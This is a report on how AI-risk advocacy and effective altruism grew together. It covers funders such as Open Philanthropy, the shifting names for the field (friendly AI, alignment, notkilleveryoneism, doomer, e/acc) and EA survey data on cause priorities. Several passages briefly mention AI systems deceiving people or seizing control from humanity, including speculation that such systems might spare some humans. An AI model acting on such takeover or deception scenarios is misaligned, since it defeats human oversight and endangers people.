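# AI-risk advocacy and effective altruism: names, shared identity, strategy and urgency

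## What effective altruism and AI-risk advocacy are, and how they grew together

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then act on what they find. AI-risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public, companies or governments to act against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. Many people are involved in only one, such as effective altruists who give to malaria charities and don't work on AI, or people who fear AI but have no theory of charity. But since the early 2010s the same people have often been involved in both, frequently with money from the same donors. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name when they argued against slowing AI down.

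Effective altruists start from impartiality, the idea that a stranger's welfare counts for as much as a neighbour's. They conclude that givers should compare causes rather than pick the nearest or most moving one. They mostly compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others already do about it), and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). Their favoured causes include malaria prevention, the treatment of farmed animals, and threats to humanity's survival.

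Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as present ones and that there could be enormous numbers of them, so even slightly reducing the chance of losing that future may be worth more than a large benefit today. They therefore care a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some effective altruists don't accept the argument.

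AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from AI, which in this report mainly means catastrophic harm. It includes work on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Testing a model for deceptive behaviour is AI safety work, while organising a petition to halt the training of such models is AI-risk advocacy. The rationalist community is the network that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason more clearly, and they discussed AI risk from early on. Many are also effective altruists, but some rationalists don't consider themselves part of EA, and some effective altruists don't consider themselves rationalists.

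### Worry about AI before effective altruism

People feared thinking machines long before anybody used the words "effective altruist". In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that intelligent machines might eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field. The argument took roughly its modern form in the 1960s. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published an article on the moral consequences of automation in 1960. More than fifty years later Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two academics who work on AI risk, credited him with clearly stating the central problem, which is that people may be unable to predict or undo what a machine does when they give it objectives and it is better at pursuing objectives than they are.

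The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993, and the computer scientist Bill Joy published the essay "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000.

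Fear of AI can evidently arise without effective altruism, or even without the people who later brought that fear into effective altruism. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar, discussed the risk at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes. When staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed his analysis in 2013, they judged that it appeared to be independent of their own tradition.

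### How the two communities met

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000 to build a self-improving AI, which they hoped to make friendly. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the donors and organisations in this area, Campos and Schiff date the institute's change of direction to 2005, after staff had realised that a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm, even cause extinction. Also in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks. Both institutes had close ties to transhumanism, a movement whose members look forward to a "post-human" future, and Bostrom talked with MIRI's members on mailing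 lists for more than a decade.

The rationalist community came next. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote extensively there, and his posts became the initial content for LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

Effective altruism began with charity. In the United States, GiveWell looked for charities with good evidence behind them. At Oxford in 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, usually a tenth, to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the rough length of a working life, had a soft launch in February 2011. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) recalled that this shifted attention in Oxford from charity alone to how to live ethically in general. The shift probably helped bring AI risk into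 effective altruism, because people planning a forty-year career could choose to study it even though donors in 2011 had few places to send money for it.

In early December 2011, seventeen people voted on a name for the charity that would house both Oxford projects and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not meant it for public use, but it spread to the whole movement. Nothing in the name or the usual definitions concerns AI. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could endorse.

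The movement's funders took some persuading about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, went on to run Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder (today Coefficient Giving), which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He first encountered the argument about AI in 2007. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he was put off because almost nobody with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons and weren't bothering to argue. One possible reason was the distinction between a tool, which gives its results to a person who then decides what to do, and an agent, which acts on its own. If advanced AI turned out to be a tool, much of the danger would disappear.

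In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that a machine far more capable than people could threaten human existence, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly voiced similar fears. Karnofsky saw how readers received the book, heard reports from a Future of Life Institute safety conference in Puerto Rico, and got to know AI researchers better. He concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, so he could infer very little from the experts' silence. He added that the attention the problem had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in effective altruism.

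By then a good part of the movement was more focused on AI risk than its main funder was. The journalist Dylan Matthews went to the EA Global conference in 2015 thinking of effective altruists as people who bought bednets and campaigned against cages for hens. In *the ai people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled that most of his conversations there were about AI risk, and that the main panel included Bostrom, Musk and Russell. He wrote an article for *Vox* worrying that a speculative technology was distracting people who could do great good for the poor and for animals. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. He also now works for Coefficient Giving, so his change of mind is not quite independent, but he wrote the 2015 article as a critic, which makes it decent evidence of how far AI already dominated the conference.

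Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued for this on the movement's usual grounds of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. His case rested on expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He thought the stakes were high enough that the cause ranked ahead of others even after a steep discount for the chance that nothing transformative would happen in time.

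On neglectedness, Karnofsky identified only a few organisations devoted to the problem. Most had connections to effective altruism, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. On tractability, he thought that researchers could already start on some technical problems and that a funder could support the slow growth of a field. He was wary of raising the profile of the risk, which he wrote had already contributed to inaccurate media portrayals and might lead to premature or counterproductive regulation.

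The money therefore went into training young researchers, fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations. Campos and Schiff find the importance of this funding hard to overstate. They describe power shifting in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI to newcomers from effective altruism who thought the technical problem less hopeless and expected AI to advance more gradually. Besides Karnofsky, they single out two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. After 2020 Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and Amodei left to start Anthropic, a rival AI company. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, according to *Time* reporting cited by Scribner, though neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president,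 has identified as an effective altruist.

By 2021, people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously were making grants, setting research agendas and running a company that builds advanced AI, but few were campaigning in public.

### Advocates from outside

That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in the field turned to protest and public pressure. People with no background in effective altruism also joined, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent his career building neural networks and resigned from Google in 2023, citing the risks of AI as his main reason.

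Politicians became involved later. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, of the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, appeared at the same event in Washington. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, reported that both men warned of potentially catastrophic risks and attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred an executive order, and Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged their proposals to be far apart. Neither man has a history in effective altruism. Some writers who want AI stopped would now like effective altruists to step back. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that humanists should take the lead.

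Sanders and Bannon have no history in effective altruism, but they may have picked up, at second or third hand, an argument that effective altruists paid to develop. Shepard and Birnbaum trace the anxiety of that autumn to warnings from researchers in Silicon Valley, where rationalist and EA ideas had circulated for years. A commenter on Matthews's post argued instead that films such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and that once language models became good enough, the Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings anyway. That claim can't be tested. The general idea did spread through films without help from effective altruists, but films hardly account for the research organisations and the trained staff.

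### Collective identity and reasons to act

The concept of collective identity, from the sociology of social movements, helps in asking what difference the connection between effective altruism and AI-risk advocacy makes. In a 2001 review of research on protest, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper defined it as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. In plainer words, it is a person's sense of belonging to a group with shared aims, together with the group's sense of who belongs. People can agree with a group without feeling that they belong to it. Two engineers may hold the same view of AI risk, but only one of them may think of effective altruists as "us", go to their conferences and care what they think of her job. Polletta and Jasper looked at how this sense of "us" bears on recruitment and the choice of tactics,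 since activists sometimes choose a tactic because it suits the sort of people they think they are, and not only because they expect it to work.

The other idea concerns how activists persuade people to act. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a research review, Benford and Snow (2000) divide this work into three tasks: saying what is wrong and who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to take part. Their diagnosis of the problem tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, for instance, peace groups fought bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

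Benford and Snow call the third task motivational framing. In his study of the American disarmament campaign, Benford found that activists gave four kinds of reason to act: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work (efficacy), and taking part is the right thing to do (propriety, or duty). The more they stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they felt they could prevent it, and a sense of duty kept them going. The study covers only one movement, and Benford and Snow call for more research on when each kind of reason takes hold. The finding might also apply to AI-risk advocacy, because severity and urgency make up so much of its message, but that would need separate evidence.

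These ideas raise three questions about the tie between AI-risk advocacy and effective altruism. Does a shared identity change who joins, by attracting people who like the movement and putting off people who don't? Does it change what they do after joining, for example by making a job inside an AI company seem more natural than a protest outside one? And does it change how urgent they think the danger is? All three are hard to answer because people who already fear AI may seek out effective altruists for that reason, so a difference in outlook between members and everyone else does not by itself show that membership changed anyone's mind.

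## The names AI-risk advocates have used and been given

Since 2000, AI-risk advocates have called their work friendly AI, AI safety, AI alignment, AI existential safety and AI notkilleveryoneism. By 2026, many had gone back to calling it AI safety. Their opponents settled on calling them "doomers".

### Friendly AI and the first "AI safety"

Yudkowsky created the term "friendly artificial intelligence", according to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. It fits the early years of the Singularity Institute, when he and his colleagues still meant to build such a machine themselves. The term covered both the problem of getting a machine to pursue whatever goal its builders gave it and the problem of choosing a good goal. A later post, *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, calls the first "aimability" and the second "goalcraft".

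Some people still like the term "friendly". In a recent discussion of these names, one reader compared himself to an ant, which has no reason to care how well a vastly superior mind is "aligned" with its goals as long as that mind is friendly to ants. But the term described a machine that nobody had built, and an ordinary computer scientist would probably have found it awkward to use in a grant application.

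In *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger, a machine learning professor who was one of the first research directors at Britain's AI Safety Institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015. In his view, people who feared extinction chose the name to make their concern respectable, because it was broad enough to also cover problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning systems.

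This partly worked. The broad name brought in mainstream scientists, but people could no longer tell from it whether someone who used it was worried about extinction. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director when Krueger joined, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

It also left the distinction from AI ethics unclear. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethicists work on present harms such as biased systems, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers concentrate on machines capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that a few months earlier he had thought the two names were more or less synonyms, but had since learned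 that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is overstated, and he finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists, who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

For a while people tried to separate the two by calling them short-term and long-term safety. Krueger and Häggström both dislike these names because "long-term" implies that the catastrophe is far off. Häggström points out that as late as 2021 forecasters tended to put transformative AI decades away, but that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

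### Alignment and existential safety

The next name was "alignment." Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented it to refer to the hard technical problem in existential safety, which is how to make an AI system that a person can safely delegate to and trust not to turn against them. The name left out self-driving cars and politics.

Several people introduced the term "alignment", and they meant different things by it. Stuart Russell seems to have been first, with "value alignment", by which he meant making an AI's goals match the values of the human race. MIRI used "aligned" for a machine that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky was using "AI alignment" by 2016, and at his broadest he meant all the research needed for running a very advanced AI to turn out well. Paul Christiano called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment"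 after Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI proposed it as another name for the control problem. Bostrom had used that term for the difficulty of getting a superintelligent machine to serve the interests of the people who built it. Christiano defined alignment as building AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want.

The broad and narrow meanings of "alignment" conflict in some cases. An AI might sincerely try to help its operators but start a war because it is bad at diplomacy. It would be aligned in Christiano's sense, but Yudkowsky's broad definition would make preventing the war part of alignment research. Christiano thought that definition was terrible. He argued that researchers should name the problem they want to work on, and that if "alignment" means whatever really matters, people will argue about the word instead of about what matters. After a long exchange about who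 had used the term first and how, he began calling his own version "intent alignment".

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific to that work.

AI companies then began using "alignment" for work on their products. OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a language model it had trained to follow users' instructions, as a success in alignment. Some people on LessWrong objected that making a model more useful was just improving its capabilities. Christiano argued that teaching a model to understand an instruction better improves its capability, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. By his definition, OpenAI could fairly use the word. But anyone who had taken "alignment" to mean preventing extinction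 could no longer tell from the word what a company was working on.

In October 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* that he preferred "alignment" to "safety", but that the meaning of "alignment" was drifting and he might need a new word soon. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) He objected that "safety" suggested the wrong goal, because a machine too weak to do anything useful is perfectly safe, and he wanted AI to make the long-run future go very well. One commenter replied that "alignment" was already broken and "safety" was the better public word. The commenter argued that most AI researchers would take a goal like "good long-term outcomes" to mean whatever they were already doing. But someone who understands that a self-driving car can crash is already thinking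 about machines that do unintended harm, and extinction is an extreme case of that.

Krueger recalls that people popularised the term "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Krueger and Andrew Critch put "existential safety" in the title of a research agenda in 2020, and shorter forms such as "x-safety" followed. The term is probably the most accurate of all these names, but it has not become the usual one. Listeners tend to drop the middle word and hear "AI safety". Many also take "existential" to mean only extinction, although the usual definition is wider.

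### Notkilleveryoneism

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky reduced "alignment" to a minimal meaning. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one major engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer asked for it to have good values. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the chance that it would kill everyone below near-certainty.

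"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a name for that minimum. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), Yudkowsky coined it because he wanted a name that nobody could co-opt. He complained at about this time that "AI safety" had come to mean fundable, relatable topics that appealed to the academic left. Others answered that people usually call those topics AI ethics. The date of his first use is uncertain, but the word was in use by early March 2023, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected readers of his newsletter to understand it. He wrote in the issue *AI 3* that he had now covered most of the classic "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes".

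On 21 March 2023 MIRI published Soares's post "Deep Deceptiveness", which he introduced as being about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Even on the website of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, Soares added the old name in brackets so that readers would know what the new one meant.

The new name had some success among people who were already worried. Scott Worley used it as the title of a short blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, in May 2023, when he was pleased that talking about such things had suddenly become acceptable. Somebody on LessWrong half-seriously suggested a similar new name for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research. The name spread little further, and Landau-Taylor says it failed to catch on among the people it described. It is long, sounds like a joke, and would look odd on a business card or in legislative testimony.

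Some people who take AI risk seriously also think the name is inaccurate. They expect that if AI systems seized control, they would more likely than not leave some humans alive, though a billion or more might die. One reason is that an AI might be very slightly kind. Humans probably wouldn't exterminate every alien if they could, and keeping some people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Another reason is that an AI might gain by trading with others who want humans to survive. Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. One critic compared the name to describing work against Vladimir Putin's power as preventing Putin from killing everyone in the United States. Someone could have excellent reasons to do that work without expecting Putin to kill everyone there.

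How much this matters depends on what a person values. Yudkowsky and Soares are longtermists, and they think humanity loses nearly everything once it loses control of its future, even if a few million people live on in a reserve. Someone who mainly wants her children to survive may care a great deal about the difference, and the slogan misleads her about what many advocates believe. At least one writer agreed to watch his wording after the critics challenged him. Worley had the opposite worry. It still felt strange to him to say that the stakes were higher than merely killing all humans.

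### Why the names kept changing

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives the best-known explanation of these name changes. The people who feared extinction had the most developed arguments and the most eminent scientists on their side, so their name, "AI safety", carried authority. People with other concerns about AI wanted some of that authority, so they began using the name for their own work. Eventually a job advertisement or grant for "AI safety" might concern racist chatbots or human extinction, and the people who had used the name first couldn't tell which. Instead of fighting publicly over it, they left it to the newcomers and adopted "AI alignment". When the same thing happened to that name, Yudkowsky proposed one that was too narrow and odd for others to want.

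Landau-Taylor disapproves of the whole movement and puts the newcomers' motives in the worst light. But commenters on LessWrong pointed out that he had spent years on the edges of the rationalist community, which may explain why even people who disliked his conclusions found the outline of his history mostly right. One commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, however, wrote that the claim that the movement had "rebranded itself" as AI alignment "seems wrong". Some people in the field remember "alignment" as a deliberate replacement for a diluted name, while others remember it as a separate technical term that happened to become popular.

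Krueger's history also suggests that the people worried about extinction broadened the term "AI safety" themselves, because they wanted ordinary machine learning researchers to join, and that outsiders did not simply take it from them. If he is right, it was predictable that those researchers would bring their own interests. Christiano goes further about "alignment". He points out that it never meant only stopping AI from killing everyone, since Russell's, MIRI's and Bostrom's ideas were all broader than that. He thinks the community was bad at defining its terms and slipped disputed claims about the world into its definitions.

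Both explanations can be partly true, since people did borrow the names and the names were vague enough to borrow. Either way, a cleverer name won't remove the trade-off between deterring newcomers and attracting support. Newcomers adopt a name because it brings respect, jobs and money, so a name that repels them will probably also repel funders and recruits.

### Doomer, decel and safetyist

As their names for themselves became less clear, advocates increasingly heard names that other people had given them. The general public is likely to recognise only one of these, "doomer". It was already internet slang for a gloomy person, one of several mocking words ending in "-oomer", and it sounds like "boomer", as in the dismissive phrase "OK boomer".

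In *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, the LessWrong writer Ruby argues against calling people Doomers, mainly because the label turns a belief into an identity. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of who they are. Ruby's concern is that someone who says "given the evidence I have, I think this will probably go badly" can change her mind next week, whereas a Doomer who does so has to leave her friends' side and join the other one. He also notes that outsiders use the word much more often than the people it describes do, and that in most other settings it would seem hostile to insist on a label that a group hadn't chosen.

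It also isn't clear who counts as a "doomer". When Ruby asked a few people at a party, some said it meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more. Others included anyone who thought the problem was worth worrying about, even at 5%, and a third group meant the researchers around MIRI. Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for people who expect a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for those who think one is likely enough to worry about. He thought it was even better to spell out the belief at length, because the extra words push people back towards discussing arguments.

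The word also confuses a forecast with a policy. Someone can think extinction quite likely and still oppose a halt to AI development, perhaps because she trusts one company more than its rivals. Bensinger has proposed separate names for what people think should happen, such as "AGI eventualists", without much success. "Optimist" and "pessimist" have the same problem. A person who thinks unregulated superintelligence would kill everybody may be very optimistic about getting a treaty to stop it, and a few people expect machines to replace humanity and look forward to it.

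The reply to Ruby is that people will call the movement something. Its members spend tens of millions of dollars a year promoting a significant political programme, so journalists and opponents need a short word for them. Critics are told that "AI safety" now means a different group with different aims, and that "doomer" is rude. Landau-Taylor chose the rude term, with an apology, on the grounds that no other clear, short name existed. It is then up to the movement to choose a better name, and its members can't expect critics to wait until they agree on one.

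It's a fair point against people who only complain about the word "doomer", but it doesn't justify using the word for everyone, because it covers people who plainly disagree about a great deal. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed concerned people whose estimates of the danger ran from 2% to above 90%. Alexander, who belongs to the same community, was still content to treat being a doomer as a matter of degree.

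Some advocates have adopted the word "doomer" for themselves. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Response to nostalgebraist* that he sometimes calls himself a doomer. He conceded that this was probably bad for clear thinking and public relations, but added that "it sounds cool". Ruby allowed that adopting the word might make it less insulting. People had called rationalists "rats", possibly as an insult, and few rationalists mind now. But he still thought it would lead people to treat an opinion they should be able to change as a fixed identity.

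"Decel" and "safetyist" are less common names. "Decel", short for decelerationist, comes from people who want AI to advance faster, who use it for anyone who wants it to slow down. The name describes a policy, but many AI safety researchers don't favour slowing down. "Safetyist" can be an insult, because "safetyism" was already a word for excessive caution. But Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, uses "AI safetyists" neutrally as a counterpart to "AI ethicists".

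### Effective accelerationism

The movement that popularised "decel" calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism". Accelerationism is an older set of ideas associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that would transform society if people did not restrain it. The earliest known mention of e/acc is in a May 2022 newsletter by four people writing under pseudonyms. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that one of them, who wrote as Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

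Verdon and his allies want civilisation to grow and use ever more energy, and they see AGI as the way to do it. They mostly consider the existential risk negligible. They argue that if there were a risk, many AIs competing in a free market would handle it better than a central regulator.

The name was partly a joke at effective altruists' expense, but it also made an argument. Many effective altruists had concluded that AI companies should be careful. By copying the first word, accelerationists could claim to be the ones who were really doing the most good. It also suggested that anyone who wanted caution on AI was an effective altruist, which was never true. (The writer Émile Torres sees more resemblance than rivalry and places both movements in a family of ideologies called TESCREAL.)

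Four anonymous people made up the name "e/acc", and it spread quickly. In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added it to their social media profiles. By December of that year Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was warning a defence conference against the "move fast and break things" attitude that she associated with e/acc. Supporters could put the label after their own names. Advocates of caution had no similar label, and "notkilleveryoneist" was never likely to become one.

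### P(doom) and "EA-adjacent"

Mathematicians write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and rationalists like to put numbers on their beliefs, so "P(doom)" was a natural abbreviation on LessWrong. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a comment there in May 2009. It remained insiders' shorthand, and something of a dark joke, until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, well-known scientists began to warn about AI, and journalists started asking people for their P(doom).

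P(doom) is less exact than its notation suggests. "Doom" may mean that everyone dies or that humanity permanently loses control. Some people give the probability for the next ten years and others for the whole century. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at several AI laboratories, gave his estimate on the assumption that somebody builds superintelligence, but many people state no such condition. The numbers therefore don't reliably show whether two people agree. Some critics have suggested that quoting a P(doom) mostly shows that the speaker belongs to the circle of people who have thought seriously about the subject. The term had spread beyond that circle by 2024, when the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

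Someone who is "EA-adjacent" typically has friends in effective altruism, reads the same websites and may take money from the same donors, but doesn't consider herself a member. People also use "adjacent" with the names of other groups. One commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay referred to grantmakers he had spoken to as "EA / LW / X-derisking adjacent", where LW is LessWrong and "x-derisking" means reducing existential risk.

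This is often accurate. But the phrase is also convenient when membership is embarrassing, as it became after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most famous donors. An outsider can't easily tell a person who never joined from one who has stopped admitting it. There is also no agreed threshold for using the phrase. One person may mean that she once attended a conference, and another that effective altruists have paid her salary for ten years. Because the phrase is so vague, critics can take it as evasion even when it is sincere. It also makes the overlap between the communities hard to measure, since surveys that count only people who call themselves effective altruists will miss those who have friends and funding in the movement but don't use the label.

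### Usage in 2026

Five years after his thesis, Krueger found that people were once again using "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing an existential catastrophe, though the term still covers more than that, as the contents of the International AI Safety Report show. He quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". "Alignment" had become the respectable word for technical work inside companies, while "safety" suggested extinction. He thinks the same person might have said the opposite in 2021.

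Some advocates had argued for returning to earlier names. *Don't call it AI alignment* argues that humanity needs to keep control of its future, and that this matters much more than whether an AI shares some particular set of human values. On this view, "alignment" misleads people about the danger and what to do about it, so the field should be called "AI safety" and the technical problem "AI control", the name Christiano had given up in 2017.

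Opponents use the old name too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote of "the AI safety community" in answering people who believed that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world. They said this community had no standard argument or single text, though Yudkowsky was its central figure. They evidently expected readers to know which people they meant.

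The broad name also causes political trouble. Krueger complains that the Trump administration and some technology companies have treated "AI safety" as a branch of left-wing politics, which lets them dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction along with it. This was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but he thinks it has led some organisations to say "AI security" instead. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. He also says that AI ethicists and accelerationists both dislike safety advocates because each group mistakes them for members of the other, a confusion that clearer names might have prevented.

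"Doomer" and "P(doom)" are still in daily use, and public figures were giving interviewers new estimates of their P(doom) in October 2026. "Notkilleveryoneism" is still used mostly by people who already know the joke. There is still no settled name for everyone trying to reduce existential risk from AI, a group that includes lobbyists, protesters, people who test models and technical researchers. Some of them would like one, if only so that "alignment" could go back to being a technical term.

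## How far the two communities share people, money and opinions

Nobody seems to know what share of the people who work on AI risk consider themselves effective altruists, and it is hard to count them because the people in the field have no settled name. It is easier to find out what effective altruists think about AI, because they answer regular surveys, and who funds AI safety, because the largest donors publish many of their grants. AI risk is now one of effective altruists' two highest priorities, though many of them would rather the money went to poor people or animals. Donors with ties to effective altruism supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

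### What effective altruists think about AI risk

Researchers have asked effective altruists about their priorities in the EA Survey since 2015. In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority". Ballan's summary for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that about 70% put AI risks at or near the top, and about as many did the same for global health and poverty. AI risks were a top priority for 35% of respondents, and global health and poverty for 30%. Respondents disagreed more about animal welfare, which 21% rated a top priority while about 45% put it no higher than the middle of the scale.

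In 2015 global health was well ahead of every other cause. Ratings for most causes then rose until about 2020, and several, including climate change and mental health, have since fallen to their lowest levels yet. Only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey. AI's rise therefore began years before ChatGPT. It also started low enough that the 2015 conference where Dylan Matthews heard so much about AI can't have been typical of the movement that year. The averages don't show how much of the change in ratings came from people changing their minds and how much from newcomers with different views replacing people who left, as could plausibly have happened after FTX collapsed.

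How involved people are in effective altruism predicts their priorities far better than their age or sex does. Ballan reports that highly engaged respondents rated AI risks, animal welfare and building the movement more highly than less engaged respondents, who cared more about global health and climate change. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 30% and 46%. Respondents overall would give nearly equal shares to these two areas and about a quarter to animals.

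People who already worry about AI may seek out effective altruism, so the gap may not mean that spending time in the movement makes people worry. People who joined to fight malaria may also lose interest in the movement as their friends talk more and more about language models. Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years to tell these explanations apart.

In the survey, respondents who rated AI a high priority were also more likely to accept longtermism, to support projects with a small chance of a very large benefit, and to expect much of the future's value to lie in the experiences of digital minds. They were less likely to think that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts, as Karnofsky at first did on AI.

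People who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category, but this is weaker evidence of a link with longtermism than it looks, because the questionnaire described that category as including global catastrophic risks. A respondent who expected AI to kill her within ten years would reasonably have put her money there even if she had no view about the distant future. The separate question about the long-term future avoids this problem, and respondents who agreed with it tended to be more concerned about AI. On average, though, respondents neither accepted nor rejected longtermism, and their answers fell into two groups.

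### How effective altruists differ from alignment researchers

The most detailed comparison of the two groups is now fairly old. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two surveys run in 2024 by AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. One surveyed about 250 effective altruists and the other about 125 alignment researchers. To be eligible, the effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and the researchers had to have a current grant. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

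Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were older. About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the researchers called themselves politically progressive. Only two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers were conservatives.

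The company also gave both groups standard psychological questionnaires. Both scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and custom. Effective altruists scored significantly higher on compassion, and alignment researchers scored significantly higher on liberty, which means a preference for individual freedom and a dislike of government control. Effective altruists were also more agreeable and conscientious. These are differences between averages, and both groups valued compassion highly, so an individual's score wouldn't reveal her group.

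More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Yet they generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict who supported a pause, and the liberty score was the most useful input. That makes sense, because somebody would have to enforce a pause. The company wondered how researchers who valued both liberty and safety would react if a government did so.

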